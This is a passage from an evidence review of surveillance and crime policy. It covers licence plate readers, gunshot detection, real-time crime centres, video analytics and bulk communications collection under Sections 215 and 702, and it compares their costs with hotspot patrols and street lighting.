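| Rate of arrests for car theft | +15.9% | Already rising for three months |

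West works for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that wants police to get a warrant before searching old plate records, but his main criticism is sound. If car thefts were already falling faster in the agencies that were about to get cameras, the parallel-trends assumption fails, and the 11% can't safely be attributed to the cameras. Police departments often buy readers as part of a wider push against car theft, as Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge. That push could have reduced theft by itself.

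The cameras may have caused the early falls too, if some agencies tried out a few before the recorded start date or if the recorded dates are wrong. In that case, the study only mistimed a real effect. The data can't show which explanation is right.

The 5.2% figure is more reliable because the two groups of agencies had similar trends on that measure before the cameras were installed. It also excludes the effect of anything that reduced all property crime equally, such as a stronger local economy. If car thefts fell by 11% and the ratio by 5.2%, other property crime must have fallen by roughly 6%, although the study found no statistically significant effect on it. Plate readers may have prevented some of those other crimes too, since burglars also use cars, in which case 5.2% is too low.

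The effect was concentrated in places that already had the most car theft, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026). This could mean, as Flock suggests, that readers help most where the problem is worst, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Flock supplied the study's installation dates and says it neither paid for the research nor influenced the results.

The rise in arrests is small in absolute terms. US police cleared 8.2% of car thefts by arrest in 2023, so a 15.9% increase would bring the rate to about 9.5%, or a little over one extra arrest for every 100 stolen cars. Few thieves would notice that change, so if the cameras did deter them, it was probably because they saw or heard about the cameras.

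Stolen cars that police or owners recovered came back six or seven hours sooner, but the study found no overall improvement across all stolen cars. Mourtgos and Adams suggest that a plate reader helps only if the car passes a working camera after its plate is added to the police list, and an officer is free to respond. Owners find many cars themselves, and others turn up abandoned or crashed.

### What happened on an island where readers saw every car?

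Atlantic City, New Jersey, should be close to an ideal place for plate readers, because it stands on a barrier island and police installed fixed readers on every road in and out. *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader Technology* (Shjarback and Sarkos, 2025) found that shootings, car thefts and property crime fell afterwards, but violent crime as a whole did not.

The study used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and checks whether crime departs from it. This method has no comparison city, so anything else that happened at the same time can distort the result. Atlantic City launched a separate crime-fighting programme in the same month, and most types of crime were falling nationally. Car theft was an exception, so the national trend doesn't explain that part of the result, though the other programme might.

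One of the evaluators, James Sarkos, also appears to have had a stake in the outcome. He shares his name with the city's police chief, whom the New Jersey Attorney General's Office quoted as "enthusiastic" about the readers. The study still reports unflattering results, including that the clearance rate for shootings rose by too little to rule out chance.

An earlier study by Wheeler and Phillips in Buffalo, New York, shows how much such results can depend on the method of analysis. Police set up roadblocks with plate readers, and violent crime fell in a simple before-and-after comparison. When the researchers adjusted for seasonal patterns, violent crime appeared to have risen at the same places.

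### How often do plate readers help solve a case?

Plate readers seem to help in a small minority of investigations. Piza cites an analysis of one large police agency in which detectives documented using the readers in 5% to 7% of the cases where they might have been relevant. The readers helped solve about 19% of the cases with documented use, or roughly 1% of all eligible cases. Detectives may have used the readers more often than they recorded, but they might also have solved some of these cases without them.

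A city-wide network of nearly 100 fixed readers in Charlotte, North Carolina, gave similarly weak results. Koper and Lum (2019), in *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, studied car theft, theft of vehicle parts and robbery, the crimes for which detectives used the readers most. They used survival analysis, which measures how long each case takes to close and can include cases that are still open.

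Police got better at solving car thefts and robberies in the parts of Charlotte with the most plate readers. But once Koper and Lum accounted for differences between the cases, the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance, the Reason Foundation reports. The number of readers in an area was almost unrelated to the number of cases solved. Charlotte also had a real-time crime centre and many ordinary cameras, so even a clear improvement would have been hard to credit to the readers.

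In Atlanta, where Flock has its headquarters, clearance rates did not rise as surveillance expanded. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) compared FBI figures for 2021 and 2025. Police solved 25.5% of robberies in 2021 and 25.4% in 2025, while the rate for homicide fell from 53.4% to 48%. The number of cameras that police could view through a shared platform grew from 3,300 in November 2021 to more than 28,000 in July 2026.

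This comparison has no control city, and one crime wave could easily hide an effect of the cameras. Atlanta's clearance rate for car theft fell from 9.9% in 2021 to 3.9% in 2024, when thieves were exploiting a weakness in Kia cars, and recovered to 10.2% in 2025 as thefts declined. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with some of the claims for the technology. Flock's chief executive wrote in February 2026 that one Atlanta detective had solved 35 homicides with Flock in 2025. If that is true, police probably would have solved many of them anyway, since the city's homicide clearance rate that year was its lowest in the period.

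### Where do the vendors' figures come from?

Flock Safety's best-known figures come from surveys of its own customers. In 2024, the company said its technology solved over 700,000 crimes a year, about 10% of all reported crime in the United States. It based this on usable answers from 123 police agencies, which it scaled up to all its customers.

Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, one of the two academics named on that study, later distanced himself from it, saying he "personally would have done things much differently" (Koebler, 2024, *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*). Nhan found police records too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistics. According to Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock's ALPRs Reduce Crime*, he planned to interview police agencies for his next paper instead, and Flock was recommending which ones to approach.

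Flock Safety's newer survey, *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026), is larger and describes its method more openly. The company used responses from nearly 700 agencies and concluded that Flock helped with about 20% of the cases its customers solved in 2025. Agencies that tracked results gave counts, while the others estimated a percentage. Flock gave more weight to agencies that solve more crimes, then extended the result to all its customers. The weighting keeps small towns from dominating the average, but it can't correct inaccurate estimates from agencies that didn't track results.

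The two surveys' results are hard to reconcile. Flock says its customers cover a little over 40% of the country's crime. If police solve crimes at similar rates everywhere, 20% of solved cases in those places is about 8% of those solved nationally. Most reported crimes go unsolved, so that would be less than 5% of reported crime. This is under half of the earlier claim, even though Flock had more customers by the later survey.

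The 20% also looks high beside the independent evidence. In the large agency that Piza cites, plate readers helped solve about 1% of eligible investigations. Even if that agency solved only one case in ten, readers would have contributed to 10% to 13% of the solved cases. One agency can't refute a national average, but its figure comes from case records rather than from a request for an estimate.

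Flock also says it supported about a million investigations in 2025. This total includes cases in which officers merely searched the system, helped a neighbouring force or used a drone, and Flock calls such figures "directional estimates". Its chief executive nonetheless said the technology had "solved" a million crimes, according to CBS News' *Flock's CEO claims its tech "solved" 1 million crimes last year* (2026).

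Even an accurate count of assisted cases can't show how many crimes would otherwise have gone unsolved. According to the City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*, police in the North Carolina city cleared 110 cases and recovered 67 stolen vehicles with Flock's help in the first half of 2026. In Flock's survey, 42% of agencies said its technology was involved in at least half of their stolen-car recoveries, but Mourtgos and Adams found no overall improvement in recovering stolen cars. Many of the cars found with plate readers may have turned up soon anyway.

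### Do gunshot detectors reduce shootings?

Research generally finds that gunshot detectors alert police faster and lead to more evidence, such as spent cartridges. SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, says in *ShotSpotter and Chicago* that the system alerts police in less than a minute. A review by the Manhattan Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, accepted that the technology helps investigations but called its effects on clearance and crime rates unclear.

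Eric Piza, who has studied the system in Chicago and Kansas City, concluded more firmly in *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* (2024) that gunshot detection neither reduces shootings nor raises clearance rates, though it may have other benefits. It might get an ambulance to a victim sooner, for example, which a study that counts only crimes and arrests would not measure.

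*The relative and joint effects of gunshot detection technology and video surveillance* (2025) tested whether gunshot sensors and cameras help police solve shootings. It compared shootings in parts of Chicago that had sensors, cameras or both with shootings elsewhere. Because Chicago did not place the equipment at random, the study used entropy balancing, which weights cases so that the groups match on measured characteristics.

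Suppose 60% of shootings near sensors happen at night, compared with 40% of those elsewhere (these numbers are invented). Counting each night-time shooting in the comparison group as 1.5 cases and each daytime one as 0.67 makes the groups match on time of day. After weighting, the researchers found no difference in the chance that police solved the case for sensors, cameras or the two together, whether or not the victim died. Weighting can't correct for anything the researchers didn't measure, such as how willing local witnesses were to talk.

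Police may need help identifying the shooter more than they need a faster alert. A gunman can be gone within a minute. Cartridges may show that the same gun was used in two shootings, but to find out who fired it, police usually still need a witness, a clear picture or the gun itself.

Chicago decided in February 2024 not to renew its ShotSpotter contract. The City of Chicago (2024) said it would shut down the sensors that September and, in the meantime, improve its real-time crime centres.

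### Why do Chicago's crime centres look better?

Chicago's police call their crime centres Strategic Decision Support Centers. The three studies of these centres that Piza summarises found better results than those for any of the sensors alone.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hollywood and colleagues (2019) | Ten categories of serious crime | Falls of roughly 3% to 17% |
| Arietti (2024) | Clearance of violent crime | Up about 5% |
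| Piza and colleagues (2025) | Clearance of non-fatal shootings | 19% to 24% more likely |

The last result is a small gain in absolute terms, because police solve few non-fatal shootings. If they would normally solve ten out of 100, a 19% to 24% improvement means about two more. Piza and colleagues weighted their groups to test sensors and cameras, and included the crime centres only as a control variable. Districts with and without a centre may therefore have differed in ways that the weighting did not address.

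Chicago opened its first centres in 2017 in some of its most violent districts, after a year in which homicides had surged, so crime there would probably have dropped somewhat even without them. The studies compared places and periods with and without a centre, but the city did not choose the districts at random.

Software alone probably does not explain the better clearance rates, because the gunshot sensors and cameras that feed the centres had no measurable effect on their own. The centres might make the same information more useful by putting it on one screen. But a centre also adds staff who study recent shootings, call detectives and direct patrols. Those staff might achieve much of the improvement with a telephone and an ordinary crime map. The extra patrol work could also have contributed, particularly to the falls in robbery and shootings.

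To separate these explanations, Chicago would have needed to give some districts only the extra staff and others only the new equipment. The randomised trial in Newark did not separate the effects of staff and equipment either.

Better forensic work may also have helped. ABC7 Chicago's *Intelligence center's expanded effort to track, prevent gun violence in Chicago* reports that police solved more than twice as many non-fatal shootings in the first five months of one recent year as in the same months of 2022. Officials credited ballistics work and a separate gun intelligence centre. The crime centres had been running for years by 2022, so they can't easily explain a doubling since then. The solved shootings include cases that police closed without an arrest, for example because prosecutors declined to file charges.

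Piza reports that crime centres outside Chicago can also increase violent-crime clearance significantly, so the Chicago result is less likely to be due to local conditions alone. The evidence on homicide is much weaker. Of 40 large US cities with regular crime data, 25 have a real-time crime centre, and homicide fell in 17 of those 25 between 2019 and 2025. Without the matching figure for the other 15 cities, this doesn't show that the centres made a difference.

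### Can software watch the cameras instead?

Automated video analysis is meant to compensate for how bad people are at watching screens. Idrees, Shah and Surette (2018), in *Enhancing camera surveillance using computer vision*, describe how operators stop noticing what is on screen when little changes for long periods. Operators looking for one kind of incident also tend to miss others. Software doesn't tire, and it can pick out the few minutes of a long recording in which something happens.

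Recognising a crime is harder than recognising a car or a face. Developers train the software on labelled examples, but a camera may record only one serious assault in its lifetime, and a hug can look like an attack. Idrees and colleagues reported accuracy above 90% on easy sets of video clips and around 60% on difficult ones. Those results are old and the software has improved greatly, but serious crime is so rare that most alerts could still be false.

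France tested the technology in public at the 2024 Paris Olympics. A special law let police and transport operators use software to look for eight things: abandoned objects, weapons, fires, people lying on the ground, vehicles going the wrong way, people entering closed areas, overcrowding and sudden crowd movements. The law did not allow facial recognition. An official committee led by Christian Vigouroux reported in early 2025 that the software was fairly good at detecting people in closed areas, but had more trouble with crowds and did poorly with fires and people who had fallen.

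Most of the events on the French list are hazards rather than crimes. The committee examined how well the software recognised them and whether staff found it useful, so its report contains little evidence on whether such software reduces crime. A correct alert about a crowded platform could still prevent injuries if someone closes the entrance in time.

For six months in 2020, planes photographed most of Baltimore during the day so that analysts could follow people and cars to and from the scenes of murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings. The planes didn't help with shootings after dark, and a person appeared as little more than a dot, so police needed street cameras or plate readers to identify anyone.

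A pilot this short could have detected only a very large effect on homicide. Baltimore had about 170 homicides in a typical six months, and chance alone could raise or lower that number by 25. The pandemic made comparisons with earlier years even less reliable. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the programme probably violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

### Does the response matter more than the sensor?

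Piza argues that staffing and an active police response matter more than the presence of cameras or readers. The patrol experiments support this, since officers with plate readers deterred no more crime than officers without them. The Chicago evidence does too, since gunshot sensors made no difference to clearance, while centres where staff acted on the information had better results.

Gunshot detectors complicate this argument because they are meant to speed up the police response. If speed were enough, they should have reduced shootings or helped solve them. Results seem to depend more on what officers can do when they arrive, and after a gunshot alert they arrive too late to prevent the shooting.

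Fixed plate readers don't fit the pattern well either. Car theft fell after agencies installed them, even though police still made no arrest in most cases. The cameras in Medellín and on the Stockholm underground also appeared to reduce crime with very little live monitoring. Visible equipment may therefore deter thieves even when police rarely respond.

Shootings in Atlantic City fell after police installed gunshot sensors, which is harder to explain this way. But a programme that began the same month may have provided the response, so the result isn't firm evidence for either side.

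Chicago could now provide a better test. It planned to switch off its gunshot sensors in September 2024 while keeping its crime centres, and some districts had never had the sensors. If the sensors helped police solve shootings, clearance rates for shootings should since have fallen in the districts that lost them, relative to those that never had them.

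## Does bulk data collection stop terrorism?

Monitoring the communications of foreign suspects has probably helped stop some terrorist attacks. Collecting the phone records of most Americans made almost no difference, according to the board that reviewed the programme, although a British reviewer found similar records useful. Most of the evidence is secret, so outsiders can't check these judgements.

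Terrorist attacks are too rare for researchers to judge a programme by comparing the number of attacks before and after it starts, as they do with burglaries. The evidence comes instead from official reviewers with security clearance, who read case files and judge whether the data helped.

### Is a small chance of stopping an attack enough?

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people. If a programme reduced the yearly chance of an attack on that scale by one percentage point, it would save an average of 30 lives a year. But it would stop such an attack only about once a century, so it could easily run for decades without stopping one and still be worth having.

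Rachel Brand used similar reasoning in her dissent from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board is a US agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, and Brand was one of its five members. She thought that asking whether a preventive programme had already stopped an attack was too short-term a way to judge it.

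But nobody has measured the one percentage point. If the true figure were a hundredth of that, the programme would save about one life every three years. Similar guesses could justify almost any security measure, including ones that compete for the same analysts. The gain also counts only if investigators would not have achieved it by other means.

Smaller plots provide a partial test of whether bulk collection works. People planning to kill ten others have to communicate, much like people planning to kill thousands, so a programme that could uncover a catastrophic plot should sometimes uncover a smaller one. If it finds none for years, that is evidence against it, even if nobody was planning another attack on the scale of 11 September. Proof that the programme prevents attacks would still not settle whether it is right to make everyone give up privacy for that benefit.

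### What counts as bulk collection?

In bulk collection, an agency gathers records about huge numbers of people, most of whom are not suspected of anything, and decides later which records to examine. The US National Security Agency (NSA), for example, collected records of most Americans' phone calls under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a law passed after the September 11 attacks. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

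Analysts had to start each search from a "seed" number. One of 22 designated officials first had to find reasonable suspicion that the number was associated with terrorism, according to Intelligence Community News' *Privacy Board releases its 234-page report, with a dozen specific recommendations*.

Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, by contrast, officials choose the target before they collect anything. They pick a foreigner outside the United States and identify an email address or phone number he uses, and American companies must then hand over his communications. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) says this is not bulk collection, because officials select each target individually.

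Section 702 surveillance is still vast, with about 350,000 targets in 2025. The ACLU's *Government Privacy Panel* reports that the program collected more than 250 million internet communications in 2013. These include messages between targets and Americans, which the FBI and other agencies can search without a warrant.

In British bulk interception, the agencies collect a large flow of communications and then select those that match particular addresses or search terms. Just Security's *The UK Snooper's Charter and the Anderson Report on Bulk Powers* explains that a significant portion of the data collected under Britain's bulk powers has no link to a current target.

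Predictive data mining uses software to search a large database for people whose behaviour resembles terrorists', and produces a list of people to investigate. It does not need an initial lead or a named suspect.

### Can software recognise terrorists by their behaviour?

Jonas and Harper (2006) argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that bulk data collection can't stop terrorism. Jeff Jonas was an IBM engineer who specialised in data analysis, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They contrasted the search for terrorists with the search for credit card fraud. Card companies see many frauds, often similar, so their software has plenty of examples to learn from, and a false alarm may lead to nothing more than a phone call. Terrorist attacks are few and differ from each other, so there is no reliable pattern to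 learn, and a false alarm can put an innocent person under investigation.

The rarity of terrorists causes the same problem here as the rarity of wanted people does with facial recognition watchlists, but on a much larger scale. Suppose that 100 of America's 260 million adults are planning attacks, and that software flags 90% of the plotters and 1% of everyone else (the number of plotters and the error rates are invented). The table compares a search of all adults with a search of 20,000 people, including 50 of the plotters, who have been in contact with known suspects.

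| People searched | Plotters among them | Plotters flagged | Others flagged | Plotters as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 260 million adults | 100 | 90 | 2.6 million | 1 in 29,000 |
| 20,000 contacts of known suspects | 50 | 45 | 200 | About 1 in 5 |

If investigators spent ten hours on each person flagged in the first search, the work would occupy about 15,000 of them full time for a year, roughly the number of special agents in the FBI. Investigating the people flagged in the second search would take about 2,450 hours, which one or two people could manage.

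Defenders of bulk collection reply that analysts do start from known suspects. Jonas and Harper favoured that approach too, pointing out that US agencies knew of two of the 11 September hijackers before the attacks and could have found others through ordinary records such as shared addresses. They therefore make a good case against predictive data mining, but not against every use of a large database.

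The second search starts from known suspects, so it can't find the half of the plotters in the example who have never been in contact with one. This is a serious gap when attackers act alone.

The list of contacts also grows quickly if analysts follow it outwards. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board gave the example of a seed number with 75 contacts, each of whom has 75 new contacts. A search two steps from the seed covers 5,625 numbers. A third step brings the total to more than 420,000, by which point most of the advantage of starting from a suspect is lost.

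Recent AI weakens one part of Jonas and Harper's argument. A language model can recognise a request for help with a bomb without learning from hundreds of past plots. But it needs the content of messages, which phone records don't include and end-to-end encryption hides. It would also have to distinguish real plans from jokes, fiction and news. The official reviews don't settle how well this works, because those of 2014 and 2016 came before the technology and the 2026 report on Section 702 is mainly about targeting, searches of Americans' data and accountability.

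### Why did the same board reach opposite verdicts?

The board began studying the phone records programme in 2013, after the NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed it. Members received classified briefings, watched a demonstration of the system and read secret court opinions. They let the intelligence agencies check the draft analysis of the programme's effectiveness for factual errors, but did not show them the conclusions.

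Three of the five members supported the report's conclusions, according to the ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. This majority could not find any case involving a threat to the United States in which the NSA's phone records programme had made "a concrete difference in the outcome" of a counterterrorism investigation. They thought the programme had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect in seven years. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

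Later that year, the same five members concluded in the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) that Section 702 was valuable. The Washington Times (2014) reported that information from Section 702 first led investigators to an unknown terrorist or plot in about 30 of the cases the members reviewed, and supported an existing investigation in about 20.

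The 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway shows why the verdicts differed. The NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when Najibullah Zazi, a Colorado resident, wrote to ask for help making explosives. That message gave the FBI a suspect and a reason to act quickly. The NSA then ran Zazi's phone number through the bulk records and found a new number for one of his accomplices, but the FBI already knew about the accomplice.

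A phone record shows only that two numbers were in contact, so it can't reveal a plan the way a message can. The FBI could also ask a phone company for a particular suspect's records. The bulk database was sometimes quicker, but it mostly duplicated what investigators could already get.

Section 702 is harder to replace. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that without it, the government generally needs a separate court order for each target and has to show probable cause that the person is a foreign power or its agent. Officials could not realistically get orders for 350,000 people, but they might well have gotten one for an al-Qaeda courier. The subway case is therefore better evidence for monitoring terrorists' email than for monitoring so many people without individual orders.

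Later reviews also supported Section 702. In 2023 the board, with entirely different members, concluded that the country was safer with the programme (Digital Policy Alert, *Issued Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report on Section 702*). It also found significant privacy risks, mainly from searches for information about Americans (Reason, *Government Watchdog Calls Out Dangers in Section 702 Surveillance*, 2023).

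The 2026 report reached the same conclusion about safety, but it carries less weight because the board's staff wrote it when only one member was left, and no quorum voted on it. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) covers the resulting doubts about its independence.

### Why did a British reviewer approve bulk powers?

David Anderson, then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, examined four bulk powers while Parliament was debating a new surveillance bill. The opposition had asked for the review, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Report of Bulk Powers Review published* (2016). Anderson chose his own team of experts, who studied about 60 cases supplied by the intelligence agencies and considered whether other methods could have achieved the same results.

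In *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, Anderson (2016) found a proven operational case for three of the four bulk powers he reviewed: intercepting communications in bulk, acquiring phone and internet records in bulk, and holding large sets of personal data. He thought there was also a case for the fourth, hacking equipment in bulk, but that the agencies had not yet proved it. He found that alternatives, where they existed, were often slower, riskier, more expensive or more intrusive.

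He approved of bulk phone records two years after the American board had dismissed a similar programme. One possible explanation is that the British used their records far more. The NSA used about 300 phone numbers as starting points for its searches in 2012, while MI5, Britain's domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to use its bulk records in 2015. More searches don't prove more benefit, but they create more opportunities to find something useful. The British agencies also held less old data, because they kept records for one year instead of the NSA's five.

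The reviewers also set different tests. The American board looked for cases in which phone records had changed the outcome of a terrorism investigation. Anderson could count a power as useful if it did a job faster or more safely than the alternatives, and he included work against spies, cyber-attacks, child abusers and organised crime. The trade magazine Professional Security gives two examples from his report, both about cyber-attacks. In one, the British agency GCHQ used bulk interception to find a criminal gang's malware on a nationally important computer network, and police made arrests. His report also covers terrorism cases, but a power can have a proven operational case without proof that it stops attacks.

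Liberty (2016) noted that the government published Anderson's terms of reference on 7 June and that he submitted his report on 7 August. A team can examine 60 cases in two months, but would struggle to search the agencies' files for cases in which bulk data had wasted investigators' time.

### What counts as stopping a plot?

Official totals of disrupted plots have proved unreliable. In 2013, Keith Alexander, who then ran the NSA, credited the phone records programme and Section 702 with helping to prevent 54 terrorist events. At a Senate hearing that October, he agreed that not all 54 were plots and that only 13 had any connection with the United States.

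Newspapers can overstate such figures. The Washington Times reported that Section 702 had headed off about 15 plots in the United States and 40 abroad. In the board's report, those numbers refer to cases, not all of which ended with the disruption of a plot. The 15 had some connection to the United States, which might only be that a suspect lived there. The board also counted well over 100 arrests on terrorism-related charges, but such charges can include sending money to a terrorist group, so an arrest doesn't necessarily mean that an attack was stopped.

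The figures officials now cite most often are even less informative about attacks. Information from Section 702 appeared in 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025, up from 59% the year before. But the brief covers every kind of foreign threat, and an article that draws on several sources may lose little without one of them. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, credited the programme with 70% of the agency's successes against the spread of advanced weapons and 90% of its seizures of synthetic drugs. If these figures are right, Section 702 is very useful, but mostly for purposes other than stopping terrorists.

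Descriptions of individual cases are better evidence. According to the 2026 report, Section 702 helped uncover an ISIS-inspired plan to attack a high-profile concert in Europe and enabled local police to identify and arrest the plotters. If the account is accurate, the programme may have prevented many deaths. In another case, the FBI stopped an American who had picked out infrastructure sites to attack, less than a month after first identifying him and searching for him in the Section 702 data. The searches helped agents keep up as he changed plans and moved between messaging services. But the agents had his name before searching the data, so the public account doesn't show whether they would have stopped him without it.

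The director of national intelligence's office supplied the concert example, and the FBI supplied the other. Both want Congress to renew the programme, and neither has a reason to volunteer cases in which the data misled investigators or added nothing. The board gave the government a classified version with much more detail. Agencies have good reasons to keep some of that detail secret, since a plotter who learns how police caught someone else may avoid the same mistake.

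Secret evidence still has some value, because seeing it doesn't make reviewers approve whatever the agencies show them. The board rejected the phone records programme in 2014 after seeing classified material. Reviewers could make their findings more useful, without revealing methods, by saying for each case whether investigators would probably have found the plot without the programme and, if so, how much later.

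### Is Section 702 still in force?

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the law lets existing court approvals remain in force until they expire. A court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

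*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that some members of both parties want to restore FISA Section 702 before the new Congress arrives, possibly by adding it to the annual defence bill. Senior intelligence officials have warned that delay would put lives at risk. More than 25 civil society groups oppose adding it to the bill and want agencies to get a court order before searching for Americans' communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, describes the question as unsettled.

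The FBI made 119,383 of these searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, a fall of 94%. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff took the fall as a sign that agents were making fewer unnecessary searches, but worried that paperwork and fear of punishment might also deter them from making useful ones. A warrant rule is also more practical now that the FBI averages about 20 searches a day instead of more than 300. The harder cases would come early in an investigation, when agents have a name and a tip but not yet enough evidence to persuade a judge.

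## What does surveillance cost, in money and in safety?

Street cameras can be worth their cost, depending on which crimes they prevent and for how long. Brighter street lighting and extra patrols at crime hotspots also reduce crime, and more randomised trials support the patrols. Surveillance systems can also make people less safe when criminals, foreign hackers or police officers misuse them. Reliable figures exist for very few of these harms.

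### What does it cost to prevent a crime?

The cost per crime prevented is the cost of a scheme divided by the number of crimes it prevents. Medellín is a good example because its figures are public. Gómez and colleagues put the price of each camera at about $10,000, or $4.48 million for all 448. They estimated that the cameras prevented about 67 crimes a month, and that the areas near them had been under surveillance for an average of ten months. That makes 670 crimes:

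Cost per crime prevented = $4,480,000 / 670 = about $6,690

The cameras therefore paid for themselves during the study if preventing an average crime was worth more than $6,690 to society. Economists often estimate that value by asking people how much they would pay for less crime. *Reducing Crime Through Environmental Design* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2019), a study of street lighting in New York, used American estimates of $4,630 for a theft and $45,144 for an unarmed robbery. The table applies these to Medellín, along with a middle value of $15,000. The top and bottom rows use the ends of the 95% confidence interval for the number of crimes prevented.

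| Crimes prevented | Cost per crime | Net gain at $4,630 per crime | At $15,000 | At $45,144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | $11,500 | −$2.7 million | +$1.4 million | +$13.1 million |
| 670 | $6,700 | −$1.4 million | +$5.6 million | +$25.8 million |
| 950 | $4,700 | −$0.1 million | +$9.8 million | +$38.4 million |

The cameras cost more than they save in every row if each prevented crime is valued as a theft, but they are well worth their cost if each is valued as a robbery. About three-quarters of the prevented crimes were property crimes, but Colombian police include robberies in that category, so the right value is probably somewhere in between. The American estimates of what preventing a crime is worth may also be too high for Colombia, where people have less money to spend on safety.

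The estimate of 670 prevented crimes is probably too high. Each camera covers a circle with a radius of 120 metres, about the area of nine of the study's 70-metre squares, so 448 cameras could cover about 4,100 squares at most. The calculation uses 5,868, perhaps because it includes squares near older cameras. With 4,100 squares, the cameras would have prevented about 470 crimes, at a cost of about $9,500 per crime.

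But cameras last much longer than ten months. If these cameras kept preventing 47 crimes a month for five years, the cost would fall to about $1,600 per prevented crime. This leaves out monitoring, which the researchers treated as free because the city hired no extra operators. To go back to 32 cameras per operator, Medellín would have needed 14 more operators on duty at all times. At a Colombian patrol officer's wage of $3.80 an hour, they would cost $2.3 million over five years and raise the cost per prevented crime to about $2,400.

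The same cameras can cost from $1,600 to $9,500 per crime prevented, depending mainly on the period used. Differences between published estimates, such as the $6,373 for China's network, may therefore come more from the researchers' assumptions than from the cameras. Nobody can do this calculation for live facial recognition, including the £320,000 trial by London's rail police, because there is no reliable estimate of how many crimes it prevents.

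### Would patrols prevent more crime for the same money?

A camera scheme can be worth its cost and still be a poor choice if spending the same money another way would prevent more crime. Gómez and colleagues compared Medellín's cameras with hotspot policing, which concentrates officers on the few streets with the most crime. In a randomised trial in the city, 50 extra minutes of patrol a day cost $190 per street each month and prevented 0.014 crimes, or about $13,600 per crime prevented.

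The researchers calculated that $10,000 would prevent 0.74 crimes if spent on patrols and 0.68 if spent on a camera over five years. But the camera figure counts only one of the nine or so squares that a camera covers. If all nine are counted, a camera prevents about six crimes, which makes it much cheaper than patrols even with extra operators. This assumes that cameras stay equally effective for five years, though the study followed them for at most about two. Patrols may also have reduced crime on neighbouring streets, and police can move them when crime moves.

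There is much more evidence on hotspot policing elsewhere. Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, combined 60 tests and found that crime fell by an average of 16% compared with places that had ordinary policing. They used essentially the same ratio as the 2019 camera review, which found an average fall of 13%, so the method doesn't explain the difference. An older method gives only 8.1% for the same hotspot studies, but Braga and Weisburd argue convincingly that it is unsuitable for counts of crimes.

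The 16% and 13% figures still don't show that patrols work better than cameras. A hotspot may be a single street block, while a camera study may cover a whole town centre. Some of the hotspot programmes also used monitored cameras or plate readers, so the two groups overlap. Randomised trials of hotspot policing have also found somewhat smaller effects than other hotspot studies.

The evidence on cost is thin. The College of Policing's *Hot spots policing* (2018) reports that only one of 65 evaluations included a cost-benefit analysis. That analysis found that each £1 spent on patrols by community support officers in England saved between £5.60 and £23 by reducing imprisonment.

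Larger programmes may return less for each pound spent. The Home Office estimated that the hotspot patrols it evaluated prevented about 1,100 violent crimes and robberies and returned £2.20 for every £1 spent. The confidence interval runs from £0.79 to £3.77, so the patrols may have cost more than they were worth. The estimate could be too low because it leaves out other types of crime, or too high because it leaves out any crime the patrols displaced.

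The patrols cost about £15,000 for each violent crime or robbery they prevented. As a rough benchmark, the £11 million that the British government is spending on more facial recognition vans would prevent about 740 of these crimes if it were spent on patrols instead. The cost of the vans can be spread over several years, but the wages of the officers they need are extra. The government can't know whether vans were the better choice until someone measures how many crimes they prevent.

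### What about street lighting?

The best evidence on street lighting comes from a randomised trial in New York. Police listed 80 public housing developments with high crime. Chalfin and colleagues grouped them into similar pairs, randomly chose one development in each pair to get extra lights, and randomly varied how many lights it got. The city put up temporary towers that emitted about 600,000 lumens each, compared with at most 35,000 for an ordinary street light.

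Over six months, the towers reduced serious outdoor crime at night by at least 36%, after allowing for crime that may have moved nearby. Only about 11% of serious crime in the developments happened outdoors at night, so the reduction amounts to about 4% of all serious crime there. That is smaller than the average effect of cameras, but the estimate comes from a better experiment.

The effect seems to have lasted. Residents liked the light towers, so the city left them up, and *Can Deterrence Persist?* (Mitre-Becerril, Tahamont and colleagues, 2022) followed the developments for three years. Serious outdoor crime at night was 45% lower inside them, compared with 60% lower in the first six months on the same measure. Arrests for serious crimes also fell, so the lights did not work by putting more people in jail.

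Serious outdoor crime also fell by 39% during the day, when the lights were off. The researchers suggest that police may have recorded some times wrongly, or that the towers made the developments look watched. The trial was also small. It had 39 treated developments, each with only about three serious outdoor crimes at night in a typical six months, so chance could have exaggerated the effect, although the developments without towers showed no similar pattern.

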